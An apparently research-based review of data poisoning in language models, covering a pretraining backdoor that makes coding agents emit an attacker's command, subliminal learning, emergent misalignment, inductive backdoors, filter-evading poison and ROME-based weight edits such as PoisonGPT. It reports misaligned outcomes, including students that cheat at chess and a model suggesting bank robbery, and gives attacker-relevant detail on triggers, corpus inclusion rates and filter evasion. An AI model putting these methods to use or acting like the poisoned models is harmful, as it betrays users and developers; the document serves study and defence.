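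The team pretrained models of the Qwen3 design with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main runs 0.1 per cent of those tokens were poison, or about half a million short documents. The documents contained text stating a false rule that linked the trigger to the command. (The team also tried another kind of poison, which did much worse. All the figures here are for the false rule.)

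They tested two triggers. One was a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to place it where the agent will read it, as in a prompt injection. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name. A user at that company might type such a path in a normal request, so the attacker would not need to do anything once the agent was in use.

Post-training had three stages, all with clean data. The models first learned to imitate roughly 140,000 examples of command-line work, general conversation and safe answers. They then trained on about 9,400 pairs of answers in which one was preferable for safety. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded them for correct solutions to 200 automatically checked command-line tasks.

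The table gives the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 runs produced the attacker's command. All test prompts contained the trigger. The last column gives the share of individual runs that produced the command after the final stage. All figures are averages over three seeds.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After imitation | After preference pairs | After task rewards | Single runs, final stage |
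|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

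Clean post-training made the backdoor more active in every row. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the model learning a conversational format. After pretraining, it has read the false rule but does not yet know how to take part in a conversation and answer with a command. The developer's imitation stage teaches it to do this, which the attacker could not. The two later stages changed little, though the task rewards somewhat weakened the rare-string backdoor.

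Results differed widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. For the middle model and the ordinary path, the final figure was 24 per cent with one seed and 84 per cent with another. At 4 billion parameters, the range narrowed to between 88 and 97 per cent. An attacker who has posted text on the web cannot repeat the developer's training run to get a better result.

### What success in 32 tries means

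If every prompt had the same chance p of setting off the backdoor in a single run, and runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 runs would be

P = 1 − (1 − p)³²

Setting P to 0.927 gives p = 1 − 0.073^(1/32), or about 8 per cent, so the headline figure would be compatible with a backdoor that usually fails. The backdoor in the experiment worked far more often, in 50.9 per cent of single runs according to the paper's appendix.

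The two figures are consistent only if some prompts set off the backdoor far more often than others. If every prompt did so 50.9 per cent of the time, 32 failures in a row would almost never happen, yet 7.3 per cent of prompts failed all 32 times. If the rates were instead spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, the average would be 50 per cent, and 97 per cent of prompts would set off the backdoor at least once in 32 tries. The real figure is 92.7 per cent, so a fair number of prompts must hardly ever set it off, while others do so on most runs.

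Successes with the rare string were also unevenly spread across prompts, though much less frequent. If every prompt had the same 1.8 per cent success rate, about 44 per cent of prompts would have had at least one success. Only 10.5 per cent did, so the successes came from a small group of prompts.

Hu and colleagues chose the 32-try measure because a widely used agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who will accept any victim. The single-run figure is more relevant to an attacker who wants to compromise a particular machine and expects it to meet the trigger once. For the rare string, that figure is below 2 per cent even in the largest model.

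The researchers counted a run as successful if the output contained the attacker's command. They used another model to assess whether a sample of these commands would download and run the script if someone pasted them into a terminal. By that model's assessment, 98.5 per cent of the sampled commands from the ordinary path would do so, as would 93.7 per cent of those from the rare string.

### The controls

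Three models trained the same way but without poison never produced the command on any prompt. The poisoned models never produced it on 300 ordinary command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of runs on the rare-string tasks when the trigger was removed or replaced by a neutral identifier.

The poison also did not make the models noticeably worse at anything the team measured. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 per cent on a set of standard tests, against 58.3 for the clean model. After post-training, they chose the right program for a command-line request 67.2 per cent of the time, against 64.6 for the clean model, and matched the reference command exactly 11.5 per cent of the time, against 11.9. A developer who compared the poisoned and clean models on ordinary tests would see no reason for suspicion. However, these models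 are weak agents by current standards, and each had only one turn to complete a task.

The ordinary trigger worked about as well on file paths that did not appear in the poison as on paths that did. After the imitation stage, the largest model's success rate was 92.0 per cent on new paths and 92.2 per cent on old ones, so it had evidently learned a general pattern rather than memorised specific paths.

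It is less certain what that pattern is. The test prompts for the ordinary path asked the models to set up software, a task where downloading a script is natural, but the team deliberately excluded such requests from the prompts for the rare string. Some of the gap between the two triggers may therefore come from the tasks. Hu and colleagues also report no test in which the poisoned models received the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. The clean models never showed the behaviour in these tests, which shows that the poison caused it, but without that missing test nobody can say how specific the behaviour is to that company's name.

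### Why 2,500 documents were not enough

Hu and colleagues tested smaller doses of poison on the largest model, using the rare string as the trigger and a single seed. With 0.1 per cent poison, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 20.0 per cent of prompts, about twice the average of the three seeds. The success rate was 0.8 per cent with 0.01 per cent poison and 1.4 per cent with 0.0005 per cent. The difference between the last two rates is about six prompts in a thousand and is probably noise. At the lowest dose, the command appeared in 0.07 per cent of single runs, or about one in 1,400. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the model had a trace of the backdoor, but an attacker could not rely on it.

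The lowest dose was 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. These documents averaged 200 tokens each and totalled 500,000 tokens, or 0.0005 per cent of 100 billion. Souly's 250 documents were much longer and totalled 420,000 tokens. The two experiments therefore used similar amounts of poisoned text, but it reliably produced gibberish in Souly's and had almost no effect in the other. With 250 of their short documents, Hu and colleagues recorded no successes at any of the three sizes.

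Several differences between the experiments could explain this, most obviously the behaviour each attack was meant to produce. Any random text counts as gibberish, whereas the agent has to reproduce one exact command, including the attacker's address. Other work suggests that the number of documents needed depends on what the model has to learn. In a fine-tuning experiment, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) varied the complexity of the trigger by requiring between one and ten strings to appear together. 10,000 poisoned examples were too few in some runs with nine strings and in most runs with ten.

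The two studies also tested their triggers differently. Souly and colleagues added theirs to the end of a passage, and the model was supposed to produce gibberish immediately afterward, as in the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues put the rare string inside a message or log extract attached to an unrelated task. The poison had not used this conversation format, so their model had to apply what it had read to a new setting.

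The remaining difference is post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining and did not test whether it would survive post-training. In a rough test of the German backdoor, they trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. That training directly opposed the payload, which a developer who does not know the payload could do only by luck. Post-training cannot fully explain why the agent backdoor was weak, because in experiments by Zhang and colleagues a gibberish backdoor survived post-training when 0.001 per cent of the pretraining data, or about a million tokens, was poisoned.

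It is still unclear whether the agent backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training corpus. The main runs all used 100 billion tokens, so count and share rose and fell together. In three additional runs with the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents, each model was trained on a corpus suited to its size. The success rates after post-training were 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 for the middle one and 0.8 for the largest. These rates should be similar if only the count matters, and should fall steadily with model size if only the share matters, because the same documents make up less of a larger corpus. The middle model's rate was also higher than the 4.0 per cent it averaged in the main experiment with ten times as many poisoned documents. With one seed per run, chance may explain most of these differences.

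### Does a larger model make the attack easier?

Hu and colleagues conclude that attack success rises with model size, and their main runs support this for both triggers. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. The three runs with 50,000 documents do not follow the trend, but the amount of clean text in those runs changed along with model size.

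Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect for one of their attacks. Larger models were more likely to reveal private text from the prompt, while the other attacks showed no clear pattern. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. Souly and colleagues found that attacks worked about equally well at every model size, but their larger models were also trained on far more clean text. If clean text dilutes a backdoor even slightly, the larger models must have learned more from each poisoned document.

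*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor, which needed no trigger, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data was poisoned, the preference shifted by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and largest models. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of the shift and the largest kept 2.6.

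The difference may arise because ordinary training is more likely to affect a preference that shows up in any comparison of two companies than a response to a rare trigger. Graf's models were also smaller than most of Hu's. But the result rules out a general law that larger models retain poisoned behaviour better. Whether they do seems to depend on the behaviour, and nobody has yet varied behaviour and size together over a wide range.

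### Getting text into a corpus

All these experiments begin with the poison already in the training data, but a real attacker first has to get it there. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, argues in its own account of the work that this is the main obstacle, rather than the exact number of documents, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could simply make the page longer.

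For years, Wikipedia was the best-known route apart from datasets that third parties publish for reuse. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that someone who timed their edits well could alter 6.5 per cent of it just before a snapshot that developers download. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would amount to up to 0.27 per cent of the training data for OLMo, an open model, which made their poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent seem attainable. This reasoning is weaker for newer corpora. Wikipedia supplied 4.3 per cent of OLMo's data but, according to Graf and colleagues, only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a successor dataset. Carlini and colleagues also studied datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. An attacker who buys expired addresses can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the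 cost of poisoning 0.01 per cent of one large image dataset in this way at about $60.

Graf and colleagues asked instead how often text posted in the public comments of ordinary websites would reach a training set. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many corpora, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of them. They then simulated the rest of the process, without posting anything on a real site. When software extracted the text from the pages, 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments came through. Filters for form, language and quality kept 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents. The chance of inclusion for a page chosen at random is the product:

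0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

At this rate, an attacker would have to try to poison roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final corpus. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible for someone with automated accounts. Getting in the half million documents used in Hu's main experiment would take attempts on almost 400 million pages. The strongest agent result therefore assumes an attacker who can reach far more pages than the gibberish result does.

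Even the lower number is uncertain. A site may show a comment form but block or delete automated posts, which the simulation could not capture. The estimate also uses a single set of public filters, while commercial developers use their own unpublished crawlers and filters. Some routes fail completely, such as advertisements, which do not end up in the extracted text. Many developers also now have a model rewrite web pages before training. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison but left about two-thirds of the false claims about companies intact.

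Filtering is also difficult because, if a few hundred documents can be enough, a filter that catches 99 per cent of a large campaign may still let through too many. Hu and colleagues add that a false rule written in ordinary prose has few features that a filter could detect. Graf and colleagues recommend using what developers know about where text came from. Developers could remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and compare successive copies of a page to find newly added text.

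Developers have an advantage in timing, because the attacker has to choose the poison before the developer inspects the data and the model, and cannot revise it afterwards. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. An agent's operator can also check each command before the computer runs it. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger to do this, and the check works even when the trigger is an ordinary file path that nobody could remove from users' requests.

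### The largest models

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest agent had 4 billion. Frontier models are much larger and are trained on far more text, so it matters more for them whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus. If it depends on share, poisoning 0.1 per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take 10 billion tokens, or 50 million documents as short as Hu's. If it depends on number, half a million documents would still be enough, a hundredth as many. The existing agent experiments cannot show which of these is realistic.

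Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because success was still rising at the largest size they tested. This is an extrapolation from three model sizes and one corpus length. Commercial training also differs from theirs in other ways. Many developers now add a phase between pretraining and post-training in which they train the model on carefully chosen text, and nobody knows how this would affect a backdoor. Developers' reinforcement learning also goes far beyond 200 short tasks. The payload in the agent experiment was a fixed command, and it is unknown whether poisoned text could plant one that adapts to its context, such as by adding subtle flaws to whatever code the agent is writing.

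A frontier developer could test this directly by planting harmless backdoors in a full-scale training run, at several doses, and seeing which survive. Zhang and colleagues proposed this in 2024. Gaperon's developers have put harmless triggers into their own, much smaller models.

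## Training data whose effect cannot be read from its content

The documents that planted a command in Hu's agents stated a false rule in plain English, so a person who read one could have noticed the problem. Since 2025, researchers have also found training data in which each example looks harmless, or at least unrelated to what the model learns from it. The effect shows only after someone trains a model on the data and tests it.

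### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the most extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. They took two copies of one model and told the first, the "teacher", to love a certain animal, such as owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers. The researchers discarded any answer containing anything except numbers and separators, and trained the second copy, the "student", only on the rest. The student never saw the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

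*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10,000 lists per student. Before training, 8.9 per cent of the model's answers mentioned wolves. Training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers raised this to as much as 50.4 per cent, depending on the training settings, when the model had its standard opening instruction in both training and testing. With an opening instruction that called the model ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9 per cent. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect with data other than numbers, including lists of names and minerals and summaries of news stories. The strength of the effect varied for no obvious reason. With the summaries, students of a whale-loving teacher named whales almost every time, but a preference for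 giraffes did not pass on at all.

In the basic control, students train on numbers that the same model generated without the instruction. These students do not acquire the preference, so training on numbers alone does not cause it. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the teacher's numbers across its answers, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order. Shuffling sharply reduced the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, which suggests that the signal lay in the sequences rather than in particular numbers.

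In some models, the frequencies of the numbers in a teacher's lists are enough to produce part of the transfer from teacher to student. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping only the frequencies with which the teacher used each number. These lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in small Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. A reviewer who reads one list at a time could not see a shift in frequencies.

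Number lists can also transmit more worrying traits than a love of wolves. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher model's activations so that it cheated in a chess environment where cheating is the only way to win. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers.

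### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. If a teacher and a student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the training inputs are about. The student therefore tends to become more like the teacher even on inputs unlike those it trained on.

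A simplified version of the argument is short. Let d be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J record how much each output changes when each weight changes. If d is small, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd. A step of gradient descent on the squared error then changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the direction of the teacher is

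d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher, and it leads towards it whenever the outputs differ.

In the film-review network, a teacher with the oversized w₃ and a student without it give identical scores on reviews that lack the rare word, so ‖Jd‖² is zero and training on those reviews does not give the student the backdoor. In a language model, by contrast, a change that makes the model favor owls is likely to affect the number lists it generates, because the preference and the lists depend on many of the same weights.

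The theorem covers a single small step and does not specify how far the student will move. It also concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas in the animal experiments an instruction changes the teacher's behaviour without changing its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation that fits those experiments better. It treats the instruction as a steering vector, a fixed shift in the teacher's activations that the student learns to reproduce in its own. The students in the paper always learned this shift, even when their stated preferences did not change. Dubiński's team found that the explanation may be incomplete for skills. A teacher good at counting letters passed on some of that skill through unrelated answers, and the student could sometimes count higher than any total in the teacher's training data, an ability that the best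 single steering vector never produced.

### When the models differ

The argument no longer holds if the student starts from different weights. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference did not pass from a GPT-4.1 model to a Qwen model, and Dubiński and colleagues saw the same with letter counting. Their best Qwen students' accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, but a Nemotron student, from another model family, scored 9.5 per cent after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3 per cent after training on a control teacher's. Nemotron could learn to count letters when the team taught it directly, so its low score was not due to an inability to learn the skill.

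Developers can partly defend against this by taking training data only from models of a different family. Tang and colleagues show that this weakens the effect but does not rule it out. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students ended with a stronger preference than every control student, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, only 19 per cent of students exceeded every control, and the median gain was 0.8 points, but one student gained 61.1 points. Preferences also passed in both directions between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

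Subliminal learning is fragile in other ways. When Nief's team removed the standard opening instruction that their Qwen student had seen during training, its mentions of wolves fell to about 13 per cent. They saw the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Tang's team produced it by training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't essential. But the training settings clearly matter, and an outside attacker does not choose them. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, far more than the 250 documents used to make models produce gibberish.

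### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment. A programmer could find the security holes in the training data but could not predict from them how the model would answer when asked, for example, what it would do as ruler of the world.

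Insecure code alone does not explain the result. When Betley and colleagues kept the same code but had the user request it for a legitimate reason, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on either wrong answers or correct answers to similar questions in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Only the wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and they did so in every subject. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtle errors, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

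How often the misbehaviour appears depends on the model, the data and the strictness of the grader. Insecure code affected GPT-4o less than bad advice did. In a separate study that Wang and colleagues cite, an open model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time and coherent answers 99 per cent of the time. When the OpenAI team mixed good and bad data, GPT-4o became misaligned only when at least a quarter of the health advice was wrong or three quarters of the code was insecure. Earlier safety training made little difference to the results of fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning, versions of the reasoning model o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones.

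### The villain in the activations

Wang's team used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation rose most on their test questions, then added each one separately to the original model's activations. Ten had a strong effect. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on text that quotes morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Among the models they examined, the rise in this feature's activation separated misaligned models from the others without error.

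They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. Training can easily make wrong advice more likely by strengthening a malicious character, which also strengthens the character's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Adding single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent, and suppressing them returned misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites further evidence that models trained separately on different bad data arrive at nearly the same internal direction.

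This is one of the better results for interpretability, because in the mixed datasets the toxic persona feature had already risen when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the ordinary misalignment test still scored zero. The damage was also easy to undo, since training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code restored the model that insecure code had corrupted, and correct health advice worked almost as well. Unlike a sleeper agent's backdoor, emergent misalignment has no trigger, so ordinary good examples counteract it directly.

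The OpenAI researchers point out that they had advantages a real auditor may lack. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, they had questions that brought it out, and they could compare the model with a copy from just before a short round of training.

### A trigger that appears nowhere in the data

In December 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that narrow but harmless training data can have effects similar to emergent misalignment, which came from data that contained something wrong. They called these effects weird generalisation. In one case a model began to answer as though it lived in the nineteenth century, although its training examples did not tell it to.

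They also described inductive backdoors. To plant an ordinary backdoor, an attacker trains the model on examples that contain both the trigger and the payload. In an inductive backdoor, the examples fit a pattern that the model already knows from pretraining, and the model extends that pattern. It can then behave in a way that no example shows, in response to a trigger that no example mentions. A developer who searched the dataset for the trigger would find nothing, because the model infers the link between trigger and payload from its own knowledge.

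Subliminal learning can also hide a trigger, here one that the researchers chose. Dubiński's team trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise, then trained three students on its number lists, using the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The students answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names, with individual students ranging from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent, and on none of the other prompts. Names absent from the teacher's training data worked nearly as well, at 20.2 per cent. The effect was much weaker than in the teachers, which answered in French on 95.5 per cent of prompts with women's names. A student trained on the numbers alone needed 50 times as many lists, and its rate peaked at 17.0 per cent before dropping to 8.5.

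Data that a company might really use can also mislead a reviewer. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, factually defensible answers about economics that leaned either right or left. They checked the answers by hand, and OpenAI's moderation filter passed them. The models shifted in the same political direction as their training data on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste, while their scores on a mathematics test stayed within a percentage point of the original model's.

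The models also became more extreme in ways that were not apparent from their training data. Their answers were scored from 0 to 1 for extremity. The score of the model trained on right-leaning economics rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions designed to bring out hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions designed to bring out hard-left views. A model trained on musical preferences associated with conservatives scored 0.65 on the hard-right questions, although its training data did not mention politics.

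### What filters miss

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters could stop a poison related to subliminal learning. The poison hides a liking for a person, country or religion in ordinary-looking answers to general questions. Unlike number lists, these answers affected students from different model families, so changing the base model did not help. The researchers tried eleven defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack.

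Some of these defences used information that no real developer would have. One filter was a language model given a description of how the attack worked and what it promoted. In the main tests, no filter flagged more than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, and the filters flagged clean examples at about the same rate. The team also had another model rewrite every answer. In GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced one planted preference from 78 to 24 per cent, but another rose from 36 to 52 per cent.

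Filters can catch some data of this general kind. The same informed filter caught every poisoned example in two datasets from Betley's study of weird generalisation, although a word-frequency filter missed one of the datasets completely. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test human reviewers. In most of their experiments the entire fine-tuning set was poisoned, so the attacker they studied is closer to a dishonest data supplier than to someone who posts comments on websites. Adding clean examples weakened the effect, which depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. This fits the earlier pretraining results, in which clean text counteracted general damage but had little effect on a rare trigger.

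Auditing the finished model worked better. When the model was asked directly about its preferences, a judge became suspicious of the poisoned model in every test, compared with 30 per cent of tests on a clean one. But the questions were much less effective when the team tied the preference to a trigger.

### Looking at what training changes

If the examples look clean, a defender can examine their effect on a model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searched for a written instruction that would account for the data and recovered instructions that reflected the hidden trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the weight changes that training on subliminal data would produce align with the teacher's steering vector. This might help an auditor who is looking for a particular trait.

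Egan and colleagues' method does not require anyone to guess the trait. A developer has the suspect teacher produce data for several different tasks, fine-tunes the same base model separately on each set, and records how the weights change. Abilities vary from task to task, but a trait that colours everything the teacher writes should appear in every set to about the same degree. The method therefore favours directions in which the change is consistent:

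û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how much the changes vary between tasks. In the simplest case, the formula divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose three tasks move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along a trait's direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along an ability's direction. The ability has the larger average, but the trait scores 1 ÷ 0.0067, or about 150, and the ability only 6 ÷ 10.7, or about 0.6.

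Removing the direction eliminated the animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with little loss of ability. Exaggerating it made the model bring up the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could identify the trait. However, the method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find. Egan and colleagues also have not tested it on backdoors, which may not affect every task equally.

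Developers cannot avoid the problem by letting the student write its own training text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) shows that misalignment can pass to a student even when the teacher only scores what the student writes. Tang's team used a similar method with animal preferences, which passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A reviewer of such text would read the student's words, but the signal is in the teacher's scores. Provenance, a verifiable record of which models took part in training and where they came from, is therefore more useful than a close reading of the examples.

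### How well anyone can predict the result

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, measured how well people foresee such effects. They showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 datasets with known side effects and asked them to predict the behaviour. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 per cent of the time, so the examples contain some clues that human readers miss. Such side effects also occur by accident. Anthropic found that a dataset for teaching business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and used the finding to improve the training of its next model.

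Some regularities do exist. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on bad advice about one subject and measured unsafe answers in that subject (p_in) and in another (p_out). The two rates approximately followed a straight line,

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on the bell curve. For a given pair of subjects, much the same line fitted models of different sizes and families. Changing common training settings mostly moved a model along the line, but training only the last few layers made it flatter. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, the slope β was 0.63 when the team trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 84 per cent inside the training subject is one unit. If 16 per cent of answers in the other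 subject were unsafe to begin with, that rise would take the figure to about 36 per cent with the steeper slope and 26 per cent with the flatter one.

The line helps only someone who already suspects the second subject and has measured it in other models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that even before fine-tuning, a model's activations on a test question partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Using this signal also requires choosing the right questions.

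Attackers face the same uncertainty. Emergent misalignment and weird generalisation at first surprised researchers, who can now reproduce them on purpose. Graham's team chose the political direction of their data but not the extremes that followed. The French backdoor and Phantom Transfer are better evidence that attackers can choose the result, because the researchers picked it in advance and compared it with clean controls. But when Draganov and colleagues tried to plant admiration for 30 public figures, the strength of the effect varied unpredictably between figures. They also planted a liking for one subject that appeared when a prompt mentioned another, and this attack worked much worse when they swapped the two subjects.

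An attacker who cannot predict what a dataset will do can test it instead. Ye and colleagues found their datasets by training a small model on one candidate after another and keeping those that had the effect they wanted. Many of these also worked on larger models and on models from other families. An attacker can do the same without understanding why any of the data works, but must be able to fine-tune a copy of the target or a close relative. Otherwise, they have to choose the data without knowing what it will do.

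## PoisonGPT and BadEdit: changing a model by editing its weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can change them directly, without tampering with the training data. Retraining a large model to update one fact, such as the name of a country's chancellor, is slow and expensive, so researchers developed model editing to correct individual facts while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The same methods can replace a true answer with a false one, as Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) warned in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which introduced a widely used editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

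### A layer as a memory

Meng and colleagues began by looking for where a model stores facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and scrambled its representation of the subject, which usually stopped it from giving the right answer. Then they restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. They called this form of activation patching causal tracing. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the activations that mattered most were those of the middle-layer MLP blocks at the last token of the subject's name.

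They therefore treated one matrix in an MLP block as a memory. The matrix W receives a key, a list of numbers k that represents the subject, and returns a value, a list v = Wk that carries what the model knows about it. Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each, and the matrix (with a semicolon between its rows) is

W = [2 0; 1 3]

Let the key for the Space Needle be (1, 0) and the key for the Colosseum be (0, 1). The matrix returns (2, 1) for the Space Needle, which later layers turn into "Seattle", and (0, 3) for the Colosseum, which they turn into "Rome". To move the Space Needle to Paris, an editor needs its key to return a different value, say (−1, 4). The required change is d = (−1, 4) − (2, 1) = (−3, 3). The editor multiplies d, written as a column, by the key, written as a row, and adds the result to the matrix:

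W′ = W + dkᵀ = [2 0; 1 3] + [−3 0; 3 0] = [−1 0; 4 3]

The new matrix returns (−1, 4) for the Space Needle and still returns (0, 3) for the Colosseum. The added matrix has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of a single list, d. For any other key, the output changes by d times that key's overlap with the Space Needle's key. Keys perpendicular to the Space Needle's have no overlap with it, so their values stay the same. A landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) would get 60 per cent of the change, and its value would move from (1.2, 3) to (−0.6, 4.8).

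Keys in a real model are much longer and seldom exactly perpendicular. ROME therefore takes into account which keys are common in ordinary text:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here v* is the new value, and C summarises the keys that the model computes on a sample of Wikipedia text. The formula makes the edited key return exactly v* while changing the rest of the memory as little as possible. It can alter every number in the matrix slightly, so no single weight needs to stand out as the oversized w₃ did in the film-review network.

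Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements, one edit at a time. Edited copies of GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one for practically every edited statement, and for 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose old answer was still correct, the models gave that answer the higher probability in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the same statement made the false answer more probable just as reliably, but cut the figure for similar subjects to 40.4 per cent.

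### One falsehood on a public site

*PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes a public demonstration from 2023 in which the company Mithril Security used ROME to edit GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. The company then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, under a name that differed from EleutherAI's by one letter.

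The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent. This is the only benchmark result that Huynh and Hardouin give, and ToxiGen does not test the edited fact about the moon landing. The result still supports their argument that a site could not keep out such a model by requiring a normal score on a standard test.

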